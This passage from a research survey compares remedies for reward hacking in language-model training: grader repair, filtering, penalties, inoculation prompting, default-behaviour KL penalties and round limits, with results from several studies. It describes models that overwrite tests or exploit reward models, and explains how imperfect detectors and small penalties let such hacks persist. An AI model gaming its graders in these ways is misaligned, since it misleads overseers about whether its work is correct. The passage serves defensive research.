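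With 500 answers to different prompts, a measured rate of 2 per cent has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the first row's difference would be clear for those models, but another training run might give a different result. In the December 2025 benchmark, each set-up was run three times, and most runs with a remedy ended with either almost no hacking or 40 to 60 per cent. If a third of runs end with frequent hacking, a single run will look clean two times in three, and three runs will all look clean about 30 per cent of the time. For filtered fine-tuning, a repeat should include new sampling, because chance partly determines which rare hacks enter the dataset.

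### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it needs | How researchers tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the grader | Knowledge of the loophole | Reinforcement learning; supervised tests measured only accuracy | Engineering time |
| Removing detected hacks | A detector, run once per dataset | Both kinds of training | Fewer examples, especially on hard prompts |
| Penalising detected hacks | A detector that runs throughout training | Reinforcement learning only | Penalties on honest answers |
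| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that asks for the hack | Both | Hacking can return under similar prompts |
| Preserving default behaviour | The starting model | Both | Extra compute |
| Limiting rounds | A second grader to decide when to stop | Calculation, and best-of-n without training | Smaller gains |

**Repairing the grader.** In the December 2025 benchmark, Qwen3-4B almost never hacked when trained on the same problems without the loophole. Khalifa and colleagues recommend making the test files read-only and checking whether the model has changed them. With filtered fine-tuning, a team can also regrade its stored completions with the repaired grader instead of sampling new ones, although the repair only closes loopholes that someone has found.

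When Khalifa and colleagues removed the detected hacks before supervised training, the later reinforcement learning reached a real success rate of about 78 per cent, the highest of any remedy they tried. Removing the hacks requires an exact correctness check, but only once.

The benchmark tested a similar remedy called screening, which excludes flagged completions from each update. Even with a perfect detector, the trained model hacked 0.9 per cent of the time, because correct answers that also tried to overwrite the tests stayed in training and became more common. A filter for supervised training would also keep such answers unless it removed attempted hacks. With imperfect detectors, some screening runs failed because the detector discarded so many completions that the hacks it missed dominated the rest. The same could happen on hard prompts in a filtered dataset.

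Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used filtered fine-tuning to repair a Llama-2-7B model that had learned to exploit its reward model. They reconstructed the reward from the differences between this model's answers and those of the model before reinforcement learning, then subtracted the parts of the reward that were unusually active on known hacks. For each prompt, they sampled several answers and kept the best one under the repaired reward if it showed little sign of hacking. They then trained on the kept answers with cross-entropy. The gap between the original reward model's score and the true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.71. The best reinforcement learning version reached 0.41 but took about twice the compute. The method requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so it can't target a kind of hack that nobody has seen.

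Any detector that helps to select training data can itself be gamed, so the second grader must stay out of the filter.

**Penalising detected hacks.** A penalty lowers the reward of a detected hack. With a perfect detector in the benchmark, hacking stayed at about zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With imperfect detectors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in one penalty run and four screening runs. But at the same detector accuracy, penalties reduced coding performance by about 2.3 points more than screening did, because they also make honest answers flagged by mistake less likely.

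A penalty for detected hacks can be too small to make hacking less rewarding than failing. In one failed run, an undetected hack received a reward of 3.5, while a detected hack and an ordinary failure each received 0.5. The detector was 90 per cent accurate, so the average reward for a hack was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, and training still reinforced hacks more than failures. The researchers calculated that a larger penalty would have lowered this average to −0.1.

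Filtered fine-tuning lacks most of this protection because it has no negative weights. A penalty that takes a hack's score below the acceptance threshold has the same effect as removing the hack from the training data. Under best-of-n, a penalised hack can still be selected if no other sample scores higher.

**Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to hack during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model associates hacking with the instruction instead of learning to hack by default. It reverses the dangerous change of prompts in the GPT-4o-mini experiment. A variant goes further by sampling with a prompt that discourages hacking and training with one that encourages it.

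*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method under supervised fine-tuning, so it applies fairly directly here. With two of the four inoculation prompts, a Qwen 2 7B base model trained entirely on hacks did better than the untrained model. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

Results under reinforcement learning are mixed. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, hacking almost disappeared once they removed the instruction, but real success fell early in training and only partly recovered. In the December 2025 benchmark, protection was modest and varied greatly between runs. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a study of a production system found that inoculation stopped hacking from leading to broader misalignment, although the model still learned to hack.

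The behaviour can also return after inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to identify as Hitler. After inoculation with one prompt, the rate at which they did so was zero without a system prompt but 90 per cent with the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that even a negated version of the prompt often brought misaligned behaviour back. Testing close paraphrases of the prompt may not be enough, because *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the model's internal activations predicted whether the behaviour would return better than similarity in wording did.

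In a dataset with few hacks, adding the prompt to every example could also make honest behaviour depend on the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead adds it only to examples with the unwanted trait and gives clean examples other prompts. For reward hacking, this requires a hack detector, and a team with one could remove the hacks instead.

**Preserving default behaviour.** Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, meaning how it behaves without a system prompt, influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Their remedy trains the model under one system prompt and adds a KL penalty for changes in its answers without one. The table shows the range of results across four test prompts in their LeetCode experiment, in per cent:

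| Training | Hacking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.3–43.3 |
| GRPO | 41.8–54.7 | 43.3–45.4 |
| GRPO with the usual KL penalty | 0 | 38.9–42.0 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 23.3–45.1 | 37.8–40.0 |
| GRPO with the default-behaviour penalty | 0–0.2 | 42.7–45.1 |

The reduction in hacking was very large and held at a fifth of the penalty strength, except under a prompt that asked for the hack. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because GRPO itself gained between 0 and 7.4 points depending on the test prompt, and results varied by several points between runs.

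Under supervised training on hacks, the penalty largely confined hacking to the training prompt. For Qwen3-4B, hacking fell from 69.5 to 10.7 per cent under other prompts but rose from 69.0 to 74.2 per cent under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has to sample a hack before it can reinforce it, and the penalty makes that less likely, whereas supervised data already contain hacks. Filtered fine-tuning samples outputs and then trains on them as supervised data. The penalty might therefore keep hacks out of later rounds, but once a hack is in the dataset, the supervised result is the better guide to the penalty's effect.

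**Limiting the number of rounds** helps most when hacks score higher than correct answers, according to the earlier calculations. With a pass-or-fail grader, taking fewer training steps matters more than running fewer rounds. A sensible stopping point is the round after which real correctness, as measured by the second grader, no longer improves. Because the second grader's scores are then used to choose the round, the final measurement needs prompts that were not used to make that choice.
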